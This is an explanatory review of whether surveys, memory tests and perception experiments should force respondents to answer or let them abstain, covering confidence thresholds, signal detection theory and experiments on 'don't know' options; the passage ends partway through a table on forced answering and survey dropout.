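# Forced answers and the option to abstain in eliciting human judgment

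## Forced answers, abstentions and the reasons people abstain

Surveys, examinations, medical readings, forecasts and paid comparisons of AI outputs all collect judgments from people, and their designers must decide what an unsure person may do. Under *forced choice*, the respondent must pick one of the substantive answers. The alternative is to allow *abstention*, which is any response that gives no substantive answer, such as "don't know", "inconclusive", a skip or a blank. The decision affects both who is counted and what those people appear to think.

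The phrase "forced choice" has two other uses. Personality researchers use it for questionnaires in which people pick the statement that describes them best from a set of equally flattering ones, and perception researchers use it for tasks in which an observer must say, for instance, which of two flashes was brighter.

### One question in seven formats

For example, a survey can ask in at least seven ways whether the government should keep or eliminate the US federal estate tax, a tax on large fortunes that people leave at death.

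| Format | What the respondent sees | What someone with no view can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Keep" or "eliminate", and no way forward without an answer | Guess |
| Don't know (DK) option | "Keep", "eliminate" or "don't know" | Tick "don't know" |
| Silent permission to skip | "Keep" or "eliminate", with no box for skipping | Move on, if they remember that they may |
| Filter question | First "Have you thought much about this issue?", then "keep" or "eliminate" for those who say yes | Answer no to the first question |
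| Neutral midpoint | "The government should keep the estate tax": agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree | Tick the middle |
| Tie | "Which would be better for the country?": keeping it, eliminating it, or both equally good | Nothing that fits |
| Probability | "What is the percent chance that you would vote to keep it in a referendum?" | Say 50, or refuse |

Letting people skip a question without saying so on the question itself can come close to forcing an answer, because people may forget that they can skip or never take it in. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, put the notice on the opening screen of its *2024 Message Testing 2 Questionnaire* (2024). In the online surveys of Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, people skip a question by clicking "Next page" without choosing an answer. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in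 *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked Americans about the estate tax and seven other issues, and showed a "don't know" option to one of two randomly assigned groups. Both groups were told before they consented that they could skip questions. The survey later asked about the estate tax again, this time showing the "don't know" option only to the other group. One respondent who had first answered "don't know" wrote in to complain that they had not found out the answer within a few pages, so their second response was "forced and therefore invalid", although they had been allowed to skip the question.

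The wording of an abstention option also matters. When Pew Research Center tested "don't know" options, it used "Never heard of this person" for questions about foreign leaders and "Not sure" for questions about China's universities, army and entertainment. Only the first label specifies a reason for abstaining. Filter questions vary in a similar way. People with a casual view can answer yes to "Do you have an opinion on this?", but some of them would answer no to "Have you thought much about this issue?"

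A midpoint causes a different problem. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, point out that "neither agree nor disagree" is literally true both of someone who has weighed the estate tax and come down in the middle and of someone who has never thought about it. Analysts who place both at the centre of a scale credit the second person with a moderate opinion. A midpoint that describes an actual position, such as "leave the tax as it is", is less prone to this problem. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) proposes having respondents draw an ellipse on the scale, so that a narrow ellipse at the centre marks neutrality and a wide one marks uncertainty.

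Someone who picks a tie claims to have compared the two policies and found them equally good. That is a judgment about the policies, so a tie does not count as an abstention.

Probabilities let people report how sure they are. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS), which interviews older Americans every two years, asks for a number from 0 to 100. In HRS's *Section P* (2020), the interviewer explains that 0 means absolutely no chance and 100 means the event is absolutely sure to happen, and gives the weather as an example. Respondents can still refuse to answer or say "don't know". Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, discuss the hypothesis that some people say 50 percent when they mean they have no idea. They also treat a round number as possibly standing for a range. For example, a person who answers 30 may believe the chance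 is between 25 and 35, and may round to keep the conversation simple or because they don't know the chance more precisely.

### Why people abstain

Answering a question takes several steps, and a person can stop at any of them. Grönemann (2024), in *How to Reduce Item Nonresponse in Face-to-Face Surveys?*, follows a standard account in which the respondent understands the question, retrieves information from memory, forms a judgment, fits it to the available options and perhaps edits it before speaking. Reasons for abstaining differ in the step at which the person stops and in the answer they would have given if forced to continue.

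Some people abstain because the question is unclear. They may not know, for example, whether to "eliminate" a tax on the rich means replacing it with another one. If forced to answer, they may respond sincerely to a different question from the one the researcher meant. Others understand the question but can't recall anything relevant, so they can only guess or rely on a general cue, such as a dislike of the word "tax".

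A person with partial knowledge may lean towards an answer without being sure. For example, someone may lean towards keeping the tax because they recall that it falls only on large estates and they usually favour taxing wealth. On a factual question, partial knowledge makes a person's best guess more accurate than chance. People with partial knowledge abstain, when allowed to, if their confidence is below a certain level, called their confidence threshold. Forcing them to answer yields real information, but with more error than confident people's answers.

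Indifference and conflict are easy to confuse, because in both cases the person may know the subject well. An indifferent respondent finds the two policies about equally good, so a tie would describe their view exactly. A conflicted respondent sees strong reasons on each side, such as fairness between rich and poor and the fate of family farms, and cannot weigh them against each other. If the government offered to spend the revenue slightly better, the indifferent person would choose to keep the tax, while the conflicted person might well still be unable to choose. A forced answer from either one reports a preference that the person does not have, although the conflicted person's answer may reveal which consideration came to mind last.

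The remaining two reasons have little to do with what the person thinks about the tax. One is low effort. The respondent could work out an answer but abstains because it is quicker, which is a form of what survey researchers call satisficing. The other is reluctance to reveal a view. The respondent has an answer, or could easily form one, but withholds it because the subject is private or the interviewer might disapprove. Forcing a low-effort respondent to choose produces a usable answer if it makes them think, and a careless one otherwise. A reluctant respondent who is forced to choose may give their true view or a more acceptable one.

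Grönemann puts several of these reasons into one expression for item nonresponse, the survey term for a missing answer to a single question:

$$P(\text{nonresponse}) = f\left(\max\left\{\frac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{ability} \times \text{motivation}},\ \text{privacy concerns}\right\}\right)$$

The fraction represents mental effort, which rises with the difficulty of the question and falls with the respondent's ability or interest. Privacy concerns enter separately because they act at the editing step, and the maximum means that only the stronger of the two mechanisms operates at a given moment. The function *f* has no specified form, so the expression organises ideas but does not predict rates. Grönemann regards "don't know" as a valid answer from people who truthfully do not know, and deliberately leaves them out of the expression. Disagreement over whether to offer a DK option is mostly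 about these respondents.

People who abstain for different reasons all tick the same "don't know" (DK) box. Bolcic-Jankovic, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Using 'Don't Know' Responses in a Survey of Oncologists Regarding Medicinal Cannabis*, cite two lists of what the answer can mean. Schuman and Presser's includes hesitancy, evasion and ambivalence, and Krosnick's includes ambiguous questions, intimidation and self-protection. Grönemann adds that "don't know" can be a polite way to refuse. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) notes that a DK response gives no direct information about confidence, so someone who is 55 percent sure and someone who has no idea are recorded the same way.

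The right remedy depends on why the respondent abstained. An unclear question needs rewriting, and low effort may call for a shorter questionnaire or some encouragement. None of these helps a respondent who has no information. Encouraging such a respondent can even do harm, since it may turn an honest "don't know" into a guess that looks like every other answer in the data.

Survey designers can offer separate options for different reasons to abstain. *Online Authentication Habits of Indian Users* (2025), a survey about passwords, first tested its questions on five people. Some did not want to disclose details of their passwords, and others could not tell whether the codes they received by phone counted as "two-factor authentication". The survey added "Prefer not to say" for the first problem and "Maybe" for the second, where "Maybe" meant that a person used something of the kind but did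 not know whether it qualified. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military uses of AI, kept "cannot assess" separate from items that people left blank. Designers can also ask a follow-up question. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes one that asked everyone who chose the midpoint whether they had no real opinion or an opinion "right in the middle". All of these methods take time and space, and they rely on people to know and admit why they abstained. A respondent who wants to hide a view is unlikely to admit it.

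### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

Whether the estate tax applies to every estate is a matter of fact, and the answer is no. A researcher can therefore force everyone to answer, check the answers against the law, and find out whether hesitant people do better than chance. In forecasting, the correct answer becomes known later, when the event happens or doesn't. In medicine, a biopsy may provide the correct answer after a radiologist has read the scan.

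Some factual questions have a correct answer that nobody has on record. IDinsight, a research organisation that works on development programmes, evaluated home solar systems and wanted to know how many hours each household had used its lights the day before. IDinsight's *Survey says* gives arguments for and against a "don't know" option. A respondent who was at home can usually estimate the hours, and the estimate is better than a missing value, but someone who was away for most of the day cannot, so "don't know" is their accurate answer. Without a meter on the lamp, the researcher cannot directly tell a good estimate from a baseless one.

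Opinions and preferences have no answer key, even in principle. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, define an attitude as a "latent, unobserved predisposition" to respond favourably or unfavourably to something. If someone answers that the government should keep the estate tax, researchers have no record to check that answer against, so they judge its quality indirectly. They can ask again some weeks later to see whether the answer changes. They can also check whether it fits the person's other answers, since someone who wants to abolish the estate tax would not normally want a new tax on inherited houses.

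Both tests have weaknesses. People change their minds for good reasons, which lowers stability, and a person who always ticks the first box will look stable without having any opinion. The same habit can also make two answers agree. A low score on either test may mean that people hold no opinions (*non-attitudes*, in the survey literature) or that the question measures their opinions badly, and researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

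### What makes an aggregate better

Most people who collect judgments want an aggregate, such as a percentage, a mean score or a verdict. An aggregate can be better in several ways, and a format that improves it in one way may make it worse in another.

The most obvious conflict is between accuracy and *coverage*, the share of questions or possible judgments that receive a substantive answer. Suppose 100 people answer a true-or-false question; 60 know the answer and 40 have no information. If the 40 abstain, everyone who answers is right and coverage is 60 percent. If they guess, coverage rises to 100 percent and accuracy falls to about 80 percent. If the 40 instead have partial knowledge and are right 70 percent of the time, forcing them to answer adds 28 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. Accuracy still drops, from 100 to 88 percent, but the collector gains information.

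Opinion surveys are subject to two kinds of error. Random error is the variation that would appear if the survey were repeated with other people from the same population. Systematic bias shifts the result in the same direction each time, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 respondents have a view on the estate tax, and 420 of those 600 (70 percent) want to keep it. With a "don't know" option, the survey reports 70 percent support among people with a view, with a standard error (the usual measure of random error) of about 1.9 percentage points. Without the option, the other 400 split evenly, as guessers would, and the survey reports 62 percent support with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Forcing an answer therefore reduces the standard error by less than half a point but shifts the estimate by eight points.

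That is a bias only if the 400 were guessing. They might have held weak but real views that happened to divide evenly, in which case 62 percent would be the better estimate of public opinion and the DK option would have introduced the error. The totals are the same in both cases. The choice of denominator also matters. Of all 1,000 people, 42 percent said "keep" under the DK format, so a newspaper could report a majority in favour from the version without a DK option and only a plurality from the version with one.

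The last criterion is fairness between respondents. Krell, in *Silent Identities*, starts from the Pew Research Center's statement that a good poll gives everyone "an equal voice about the issues of the day". Analysts who drop "not sure" answers take that voice away from the people who gave them, and if those people are mostly poorer or less educated, the result leans towards everyone else's views. Forcing an answer counts everyone, but an answer picked at random hardly represents the person who gave it.

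Elkjær and Wlezien explain how this can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 90 percent of a well-informed group have a view, but only half of a less informed group do. Among people with a view, support for the tax is 80 percent in both groups. If everybody must answer and the rest guess evenly, measured support is 77 percent in the first group and 65 percent in the second, a 12-point gap even though formed opinions are the same in both. If opinion had been more lopsided in the less informed group, the same guessing would have hidden part of a real difference. A visible DK option removes the false gap in this example, but only half of the less informed group then gives an opinion.

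## How confidence becomes an answer or an abstention

Whether someone answers a question depends on how sure they are and how sure they think they need to be to answer. A cautious expert may skip a question that a bolder person with less knowledge answers, and a researcher who sees only the blank and the answer will misjudge who knows more.

### The threshold model

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, set out a model of this decision for people answering questions from memory. A question brings one or more candidate answers to mind, and the person picks the best. They also form an impression of how likely that answer is to be right, which the model treats as a probability *p*. They then compare *p* with a confidence threshold *t*:

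$$\text{answer if } p \ge t, \qquad \text{abstain if } p < t$$

Forcing an answer amounts to setting *t* to zero, so that even a wild guess goes into the data.

Finding an answer, judging it and deciding whether to give it are separate steps, and a person can be good at one and bad at another. Koriat and Goldsmith describe an eyewitness who remembers very little but knows exactly which of her memories are accurate. Her testimony will be short and free of errors if she may decline questions, but much of it will be wrong if a lawyer makes her answer everything.

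Incentives, instructions and temperament all move the threshold. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains and a blank loses nothing, answering improves the expected result at any confidence above 50 percent, and a heavier penalty raises that figure. Instructions can move the threshold even when no money is at stake. People told to be less inhibited in a memory test report more items, though most of the extra ones are wrong. As for temperament, *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) cites work by Law and colleagues, who gave people several visual tasks with an "Uncertain" button and found that some tended to use it more than others.

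### What a threshold gains and costs

Suppose a person has a best answer to each of 100 questions, holding 40 of these answers with 95 percent confidence, 30 with 75 percent and 30 with 55 percent. The person is well calibrated, meaning that 95 percent of the answers in the first group are right, 75 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third. The table gives expected results, so some counts end in a half.

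| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (forced) | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% | 0 |
| 60% | 70 | 60.5 | 9.5 | 86% | 16.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 39 |

The 60 percent threshold raises accuracy by about nine points and discards 30 answers, of which 16.5 were right and 13.5 wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the answers will be used. If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the collector loses slightly, because more than half of the discarded answers were right. The shorter list is better if each wrong answer leads to a serious mistake.

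The tradeoff also gets worse as the threshold rises. A 60 percent threshold loses about 1.2 right answers for each wrong one it removes. Raising it from 60 to 80 percent loses three right answers for each additional wrong one removed.

Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern when they simulated a person whose answers were spread evenly over all levels of confidence, again with perfect calibration. If confidence can take any value from 0 to 1, the results follow two short formulas:

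$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+t}{2}, \qquad \text{share of all questions answered correctly} = \frac{1-t^2}{2}$$

With forced answers (*t* = 0), accuracy on the questions answered and the share of all questions answered correctly are both 50 percent. A threshold of 0.5 raises accuracy to 75 percent and lowers the share answered correctly to 37.5 percent. At 0.9, accuracy is 95 percent, but the person correctly answers fewer than one question in ten. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore loses more than twice as many correct answers as raising it from 0 to 0.5, for a smaller gain in accuracy.

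### Why perception researchers force a choice

Two people could have the same 100 answers and the same confidence in them, but one might have a threshold of 60 percent and the other 80 percent. The person with the 80 percent threshold would look more knowledgeable to a researcher who measures accuracy (95 against 86 percent) but less knowledgeable to one who counts right answers (38 against 60.5).

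Perception researchers faced a similar problem when testing whether people could detect faint lights and sounds. In a yes/no task, the observer gets one stimulus at a time and says whether it contained a signal. Someone eager to say "yes" will catch nearly every signal but also report many that were never there.

Signal detection theory treats how well people can tell signal from noise separately from how willing they are to say "yes". In the standard version, which Landy gives in *Signal Detection Theory*, each trial produces evidence in the observer's mind, and its strength varies randomly even when the stimulus stays the same. Without a signal, the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A signal shifts the curve to the right by a distance *d'* ("d prime"), which measures how well the observer can tell signal from noise. The observer says "yes" when the evidence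 exceeds a criterion, and where they set it reflects how willing they are to say "yes".

In an experiment where half the trials contain a signal, an observer with *d'* = 1 is right on 69 percent of trials if the criterion lies midway between the two curves. If the observer becomes stricter and moves the criterion one standard deviation to the right, false alarms fall from 31 to 7 percent, but the share of signals detected also falls, from 69 to 31 percent. Accuracy drops to 62 percent, although the observer's eyesight has not changed.

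A researcher can correct for this by estimating *d'* from the rates of hits and false alarms. The alternative is to change the task. In two-alternative forced choice, the observer gets two stimuli on every trial, exactly one of which contains the signal, and must say which. Nobody can favour or avoid "yes", because it is not on offer. The best strategy is to choose the stimulus with the stronger evidence. The difference between two independent measurements has mean *d'* and standard deviation √2, so the proportion of correct answers is

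$$P_{\text{forced choice}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{yes/no}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*, and the yes/no formula assumes an unbiased criterion. For *d'* = 1, forced choice gives about 76 percent and yes/no about 69 percent. The observer is no sharper in the first task. They simply have two pieces of evidence to compare, so raw percentages from the two formats should not be set side by side.

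The forced-choice percentage also summarizes yes/no performance across every level of caution. If a researcher plots hits against false alarms in the yes/no task as the criterion moves from strict to lax, the area under the curve equals the proportion correct in forced choice.

Psychophysicists often call the method "bias-free", which is a slight overstatement. Landy points out that when the two stimuli come one after the other, people often favour one position. But this bias is easier to deal with than differences in willingness to say "yes", since the experimenter can put the signal in each position equally often.

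The case for forcing an answer is strong here because the experimenter controls the signal. One of the two options is always right, and even an answer that feels like a guess is evidence of what the observer could see. Neither is true of a survey question about the estate tax.

Forcing people to answer also hides which answers they would have chosen to give. Koriat and Goldsmith object that signal detection theory, as memory researchers usually apply it, treats confidence as a direct measure of memory strength, so it cannot describe an eyewitness who remembers little but knows which memories to trust. *No Special K!* (2007) offers a signal detection account that covers free reports, in which people may withhold answers. It uses type-2 detection, in which the "signal" is the correctness of one's own answer, and tests the account with questions from the SAT, the US college admission test.

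### Free and forced reports from memory

To test their model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. One group wrote their own answers and another chose from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. They then retook the test and could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost either one shekel or ten.

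| | Forced: share of questions answered correctly | Free, penalty of 1: accuracy | Free, penalty of 1: share of questions answered correctly | Free, penalty of 10: accuracy | Free, penalty of 10: share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Five options | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

In both formats, permission to abstain greatly raised accuracy but reduced the number of right answers. The first row understates how much the heavier penalty reduced right answers, because the students who faced it had also done better on the forced test. After adjusting for this difference and pooling the two formats, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the heavier penalty raised accuracy from 81.4 to 88.7 percent and lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 44.6 to 39.1 percent.

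The students did not remember any better when money was at stake. Only 1.1 percent of their answers changed between the two rounds, so nearly all of the gain came from withholding answers they had already given. A simple confidence threshold for each student correctly predicted 92 percent of the decisions to answer or abstain. The average threshold was 0.61 under the light penalty and 0.84 under the heavy one, while the best thresholds given the payoffs were 0.50 and 0.91. The students therefore moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Both averages are upper estimates, so the students may have been even less cautious under the heavy penalty. Landy reports that observers in perception experiments also shift their criterion by less than the payoffs justify.

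Researchers who study eyewitnesses recommend asking for an open account before asking specific questions, because open accounts tend to be more accurate. In earlier experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith varied the type of question and the freedom to abstain separately. When people could skip questions, they were about as accurate choosing from a list as producing an answer unaided. Open accounts were accurate in these experiments because people were free to leave things out.

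### How often people opt out, and how sure they are when they do

Koriat and Goldsmith's model doesn't account for time, although someone who abstains after a long struggle has wasted that time. Ackerman studied when people give up, using three experiments with 596 participants. The third was a new analysis of existing data. The tasks were word analogies with four options ("chick is to hen as calf is to ...") and general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Everyone first had to choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. Most groups could then submit the answer or opt out, for example by clicking "I don't know". This let Ackerman examine the answers that people had in mind but withheld.

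How often people opted out varied widely. On the analogies, most groups opted out of about 12 to 15 percent of the items. The figure was 23 percent in a group that started with a 60-pence bonus, lost four pence for each wrong answer and gained nothing for a right one. On the general-knowledge questions, people with an "I don't know" button used it for about 41 percent of the items. Those who could avoid answering only by paying a penny for help did so for 17 percent. Changing the button's label from "I don't know" to "Better skip it" made no detectable difference.

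Average confidence in the withheld answers varied much less. It was between 30 and 39 percent in the first and third experiments and between 43 and 47 percent in the second. The second experiment's average may have been higher because its rating scale started at 25 percent, while the others started at zero. Within each experiment, Ackerman found no significant difference in this average between incentives or button labels.

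People who took longer on the analogies submitted answers in which they had less confidence, as if they had lowered their standards while they worked. But the answers they withheld after a long time were about as doubtful as those they withheld quickly, so a slow "don't know" seems to reflect the same degree of doubt as a fast one.

Ackerman concludes that people opt out below a stable level of confidence. The evidence for stability over time is good, but the evidence for stability across incentives is weaker, because it relies on the average confidence of withheld answers, which is not the threshold itself. In the example with 100 answers, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 percent doubles the number of abstentions but raises their average confidence only from 55 to 65 percent. Opting out nearly doubled in the group that could only lose money, and average confidence in its withheld answers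 was 47 percent, against 43 percent in the comparison group. That difference was not significant, but the threshold may still have moved. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated the threshold directly and found that it rose with the penalty.

Thresholds do not always follow incentives closely. Members of the same group could have kept the whole bonus by opting out of every item, but only one of the 63 did. Ackerman suggests that people may enjoy hard problems or worry about their reputation on the platform that recruited them.

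Many of the withheld answers reflected partial knowledge. On the analogies, 30 to 48 percent of withheld answers were correct, depending on the group, whereas blind guessing would get 25 percent right. The submitted answers were correct 70 to 77 percent of the time.

### When confidence is a poor guide

A threshold removes errors only if people feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. The degree to which confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is called *resolution*, and good calibration does not guarantee it. If the person in the example had put 77 percent confidence on all 100 answers, they would have been perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. A higher threshold can correct for someone who abstains too rarely because they are always ten points too confident, but no threshold can correct for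 a lack of resolution.

Suppose the person still reports 95, 75 and 55 percent confidence, but the answers in all three groups are right 77 percent of the time. A 60 percent threshold now discards 23 right answers and seven wrong ones, and accuracy stays at 77 percent. If people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, letting them abstain would lower accuracy.

Koriat and Goldsmith came close to the case of no resolution in a second experiment. They gave 30 students a test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as what the capital of Australia is, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On ordinary questions, freedom to abstain raised accuracy from 27.9 to 75.0 percent. On deceptive questions, accuracy rose from 11.8 to 21.0 percent, far below the 50 percent the students needed to break even.

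The deceptive questions were also harder, which might have explained the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore assembled a set of non-deceptive questions on which forced accuracy was just as low, at 11.2 percent. Freedom to abstain raised accuracy on that set to 63.0 percent. The students had used similar thresholds for ordinary and deceptive questions, so the difference did not come from a change in caution. They could not tell that their confidence had stopped being informative. Asking a larger crowd would not remove the error, since many people share the belief about Sydney.

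Confidence usually follows accuracy in perception too, but Rahnev notes in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* that researchers have found many ways to raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *The limits of metacognitive control during perceptual decision-making*, Al Dowaji, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether skipping helps when people must judge quickly. Participants had 1.5 seconds to say which of two squares was flickering more often, and they were right 82 percent of the time whether or not they could skip. A second group, who lost three points for an error instead of one, skipped more but were no more accurate. In a third experiment, people judged whether there were more red or green dots, and they skipped more often when the mixture was close to even. They could evidently tell which trials were hard, yet their error rate did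 not fall.

The first of these results is weak evidence against skipping, because participants skipped too rarely for accuracy to rise much. The other two are harder to dismiss. Al Dowaji and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to skip itself takes effort, which people under a deadline can hardly spare. Their accuracy score also counted late responses as failures, so time spent on that decision could have offset part of the benefit of skipping.

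## Opinion surveys: what people say when "don't know" is removed

In 1978, the General Social Survey, a long-running interview survey of American adults, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question did not mention "don't know", 4.7 percent of people gave that answer, compared with 22.4 percent when it did. About one person in six would therefore take a political position if "don't know" was not mentioned but decline to if it was. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether these extra answers reflect real opinions.

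### Invented opinions or saved effort

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on major political issues but give one when asked. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews his evidence, which came from interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to policy questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, at about 0.3 to 0.5. Many people switched sides, yet the totals for each side hardly changed. The answers also correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. If opinions had drifted steadily, a correlation of 0.4 over two years would have fallen to about 0.16 over four.

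Converse proposed that the public consisted of people with fixed views and people who picked an answer at random at each interview. If 300 of 1,000 respondents have a fixed view and 700 toss a coin, about 350 people will switch sides between the first two interviews. All of them are coin-tossers, so their third answers should be unrelated to their second. The 650 who repeat their first answer are the 300 with fixed views and the other 350 coin-tossers. About 475 of them, or 73 percent, should give the same answer a third time. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, Converse's model predicted the actual correlations almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse concluded that a small number of people had genuinely changed their minds.

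Several critics blamed the questions instead. Someone with a steady attitude may answer a vague question differently each time because neither option quite matches what they think. Smith adds that the line between an attitude and a non-attitude is unclear. Someone who has never considered an issue may still understand the question and react to it sincerely, and that person doesn't clearly belong to either of Converse's two groups.

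People give opinions on matters they know little about. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96 percent had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, although 25 percent did not know whether the budget was balanced. In another survey, between 14 and 47 percent of those who could not define a term in a question answered the question anyway. This evidence is weaker than Converse's, since someone can reasonably dislike deficits without knowing whether the government is running one.

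The psychologist Jon Krosnick offered a different account in 1991, based on satisficing. He argued that many people who choose "don't know" have a view, or could form one with a little thought, so removing the option recovers opinions the survey would otherwise lose.

Both accounts predict that more people will abstain when a "don't know" option is visible, especially if they are less informed or the question is harder. Nearly every study finds these patterns, so they do not show which account is right. The table lists results that could distinguish the two accounts.

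| Result | If people without the option guess | If people without the option report real views |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency when the same people answer again | Lower without the option | About the same |
| Balance of opinion among those who answer | Closer to 50–50 without the option | About the same |
| Confidence of those who answer | Lower without the option | No clear prediction |
| Time taken when the option is available | No clear prediction | Shorter |

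A third possibility, which Elkjær and Wlezien take from work by Zaller and Feldman, is that people without a settled opinion answer from whatever consideration comes to mind, such as a general dislike of taxes. Their answers would not be random, so they could push the balance of opinion in either direction. The answers could even be consistent over time, if the same consideration came to mind each time people were asked.

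### The case for leaving the option out

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, compared the two accounts using nine experiments in three household surveys, conducted around 1990 in person or by telephone. Only some respondents were offered a "don't know" option. People chose it even on familiar subjects. When interviewers offered it in a question about party identification, 12.5 percent of respondents took it, compared with 1.0 percent who said "don't know" when it was not offered.

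The option appealed most to people with the least education, which fits both accounts. It also appealed more to people who put little effort into the interview, and people chose it more often on questions late in the survey. These results favour satisficing, since people become tired during an interview but do not become less informed. People were also more likely to choose the option when they answered in secret than when they answered aloud. Krosnick and colleagues attribute this to people making less effort when nobody is watching. But secrecy also makes it less embarrassing to admit having no opinion, so Converse's account could explain this result too.

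The most direct test was whether people gave the same answer when interviewers asked them again. If those who would have chosen "don't know" were guessing, the group without the option should have been less consistent. Krosnick and colleagues simulated how much less consistent it would be if all of these people answered at random.

A simple version of the calculation shows why random answers lower consistency. If a share *q* of respondents answer at random and the rest have an over-time correlation of *r*, the correlation in the whole group is roughly

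$$r_{\text{all}} = (1-q)\,r$$

If 18 percent of people guess, a correlation of 0.60 falls to about 0.49. In the simulation, random answers lowered the consistency coefficients by about 0.11. The actual difference between the groups was 0.03. Even if guessing caused all of that difference, only about a quarter (0.03 divided by 0.11) of the would-be abstainers could have been guessing.

Krosnick and colleagues also varied the content of a question to see whether people's answers would change. Answers changed as much among people who weren't offered a "don't know" option as among people who were. The researchers concluded that offering the option may not improve the quality of answers and may prevent surveys from recording meaningful opinions.

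These results are strong evidence that most of the extra answers were not random. They are weaker evidence that the answers expressed opinions people already held, because someone who relies on the same general cue in both interviews will also look consistent. In addition, respondents who were not offered a DK option could still say they didn't know, and those with the least idea may have done so.

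### Why permission to skip is not enough

Many survey organisations followed this advice and left out the DK option, and they kept doing so as surveys moved online. Online surveys usually let people skip questions, but hardly anyone does, so skipping does little to replace the option respondents have in an interview to avoid answering.

Elkjær and Wlezien recruited 4,810 Americans from the online panel Prolific in late 2022 and asked for their views on eight policies. Respondents who saw a "don't know" option chose it or skipped the question 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15 percent), while those who could only skip did so ten times out of 19,240 (0.05 percent). On the estate tax, 38.5 percent of those who saw the "don't know" option chose it.

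*Public opinion without opinions?* (Van de Maat, 2019) found much the same in the Netherlands. In 2012, 5,728 members of an online panel answered 14 opinion questions in one of four formats.

| Format | Average share of questions without an answer |
|---|---|
| "Don't know" mentioned in the question and listed as an answer | 16% |
| "Don't know" listed as an answer only | 14% |
| Permission to skip, explained once at the start | 1% |
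| Forced choice | 0% |

Many more people abstained when "don't know" was listed as an answer, but mentioning it in the question as well made little difference. When asked whether the United Nations has too little power, 35 percent of people chose "don't know" from the list, but only 4 percent skipped the question when that was the only way to abstain.

This panel's members could not normally skip questions, so some may have missed or forgotten the instruction, and a more prominent reminder might raise the rate of skipping. But the two studies were run in different countries, with different panels and questions, and both found that people gave almost as many answers when silently permitted to skip as when forced to choose. Researchers who rely on silent permission cannot take a lack of blanks as evidence that everyone has an opinion.

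The results of Krosnick and colleagues apply only in part to online surveys. Elkjær and Wlezien report a median "don't know" rate of about 4 percent in a large collection of American polls, most of them conducted by telephone. Pew Research Center reports that people skip questions much less often online than when they speak to an interviewer. Leaving out a "don't know" option therefore puts more pressure on online respondents than it did on the people in the original experiments.

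### Asking again after a non-answer

Surveys can also prompt people who leave a question blank. Ghassim (2025), in *The Effects of Interactive Requests*, tested a message that appeared when people tried to move on without answering. It asked them to answer but let them skip the question if they confirmed that they wanted to. The experiment involved 32,319 people in ten countries. A random half of them were also offered a "don't know" option, and choosing it did not trigger the message.

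The message reduced non-answers by 19 to 22 percent on four of six questions and had no clear effect on the other two. Among people who weren't given a "don't know" option, the reduction ranged from 10 to 47 percent, depending on the question. But non-answers were rare even without the message, with a median rate of 2.7 percent, and the four clear reductions amounted to 0.5 to 0.8 percent of all responses.

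Ghassim suggests that such a message might work by reminding people of a question they had overlooked, persuading them that their answer matters, or making skipping slower than answering. The first explanation is unrelated to either account, while the other two fit satisficing. The experiment did not distinguish among the three. Most people who left a question blank still left it blank after seeing the message, and some of them presumably had no answer to give.

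To check the quality of answers, Ghassim asked where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The share of correct answers did not change, which Ghassim takes as evidence that the message did no harm. But the message added so few answers that the test could hardly have detected any harm. If an extra 0.7 percent of people had answered and all been wrong, the share correct would have fallen by less than a percentage point.

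### Compulsory answers and people who quit

Survey software can also block the next page until the respondent answers. People who object can give a false answer or leave the survey. Psychologists use the term *reactance* for the resistance people feel when someone takes away a choice they thought they had.

Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, tested forced answering with 625 students at two German universities. The questionnaire had about 100 items on relationships and sex, topics on which many students had reasons to withhold an answer. Each student was randomly assigned one of three versions. The first let students skip any question. The second showed an error page whenever they tried to skip one. The third also required an answer but offered "prefer not to answer" as an option.

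| | Free to skip | Compulsory | Compulsory, with "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
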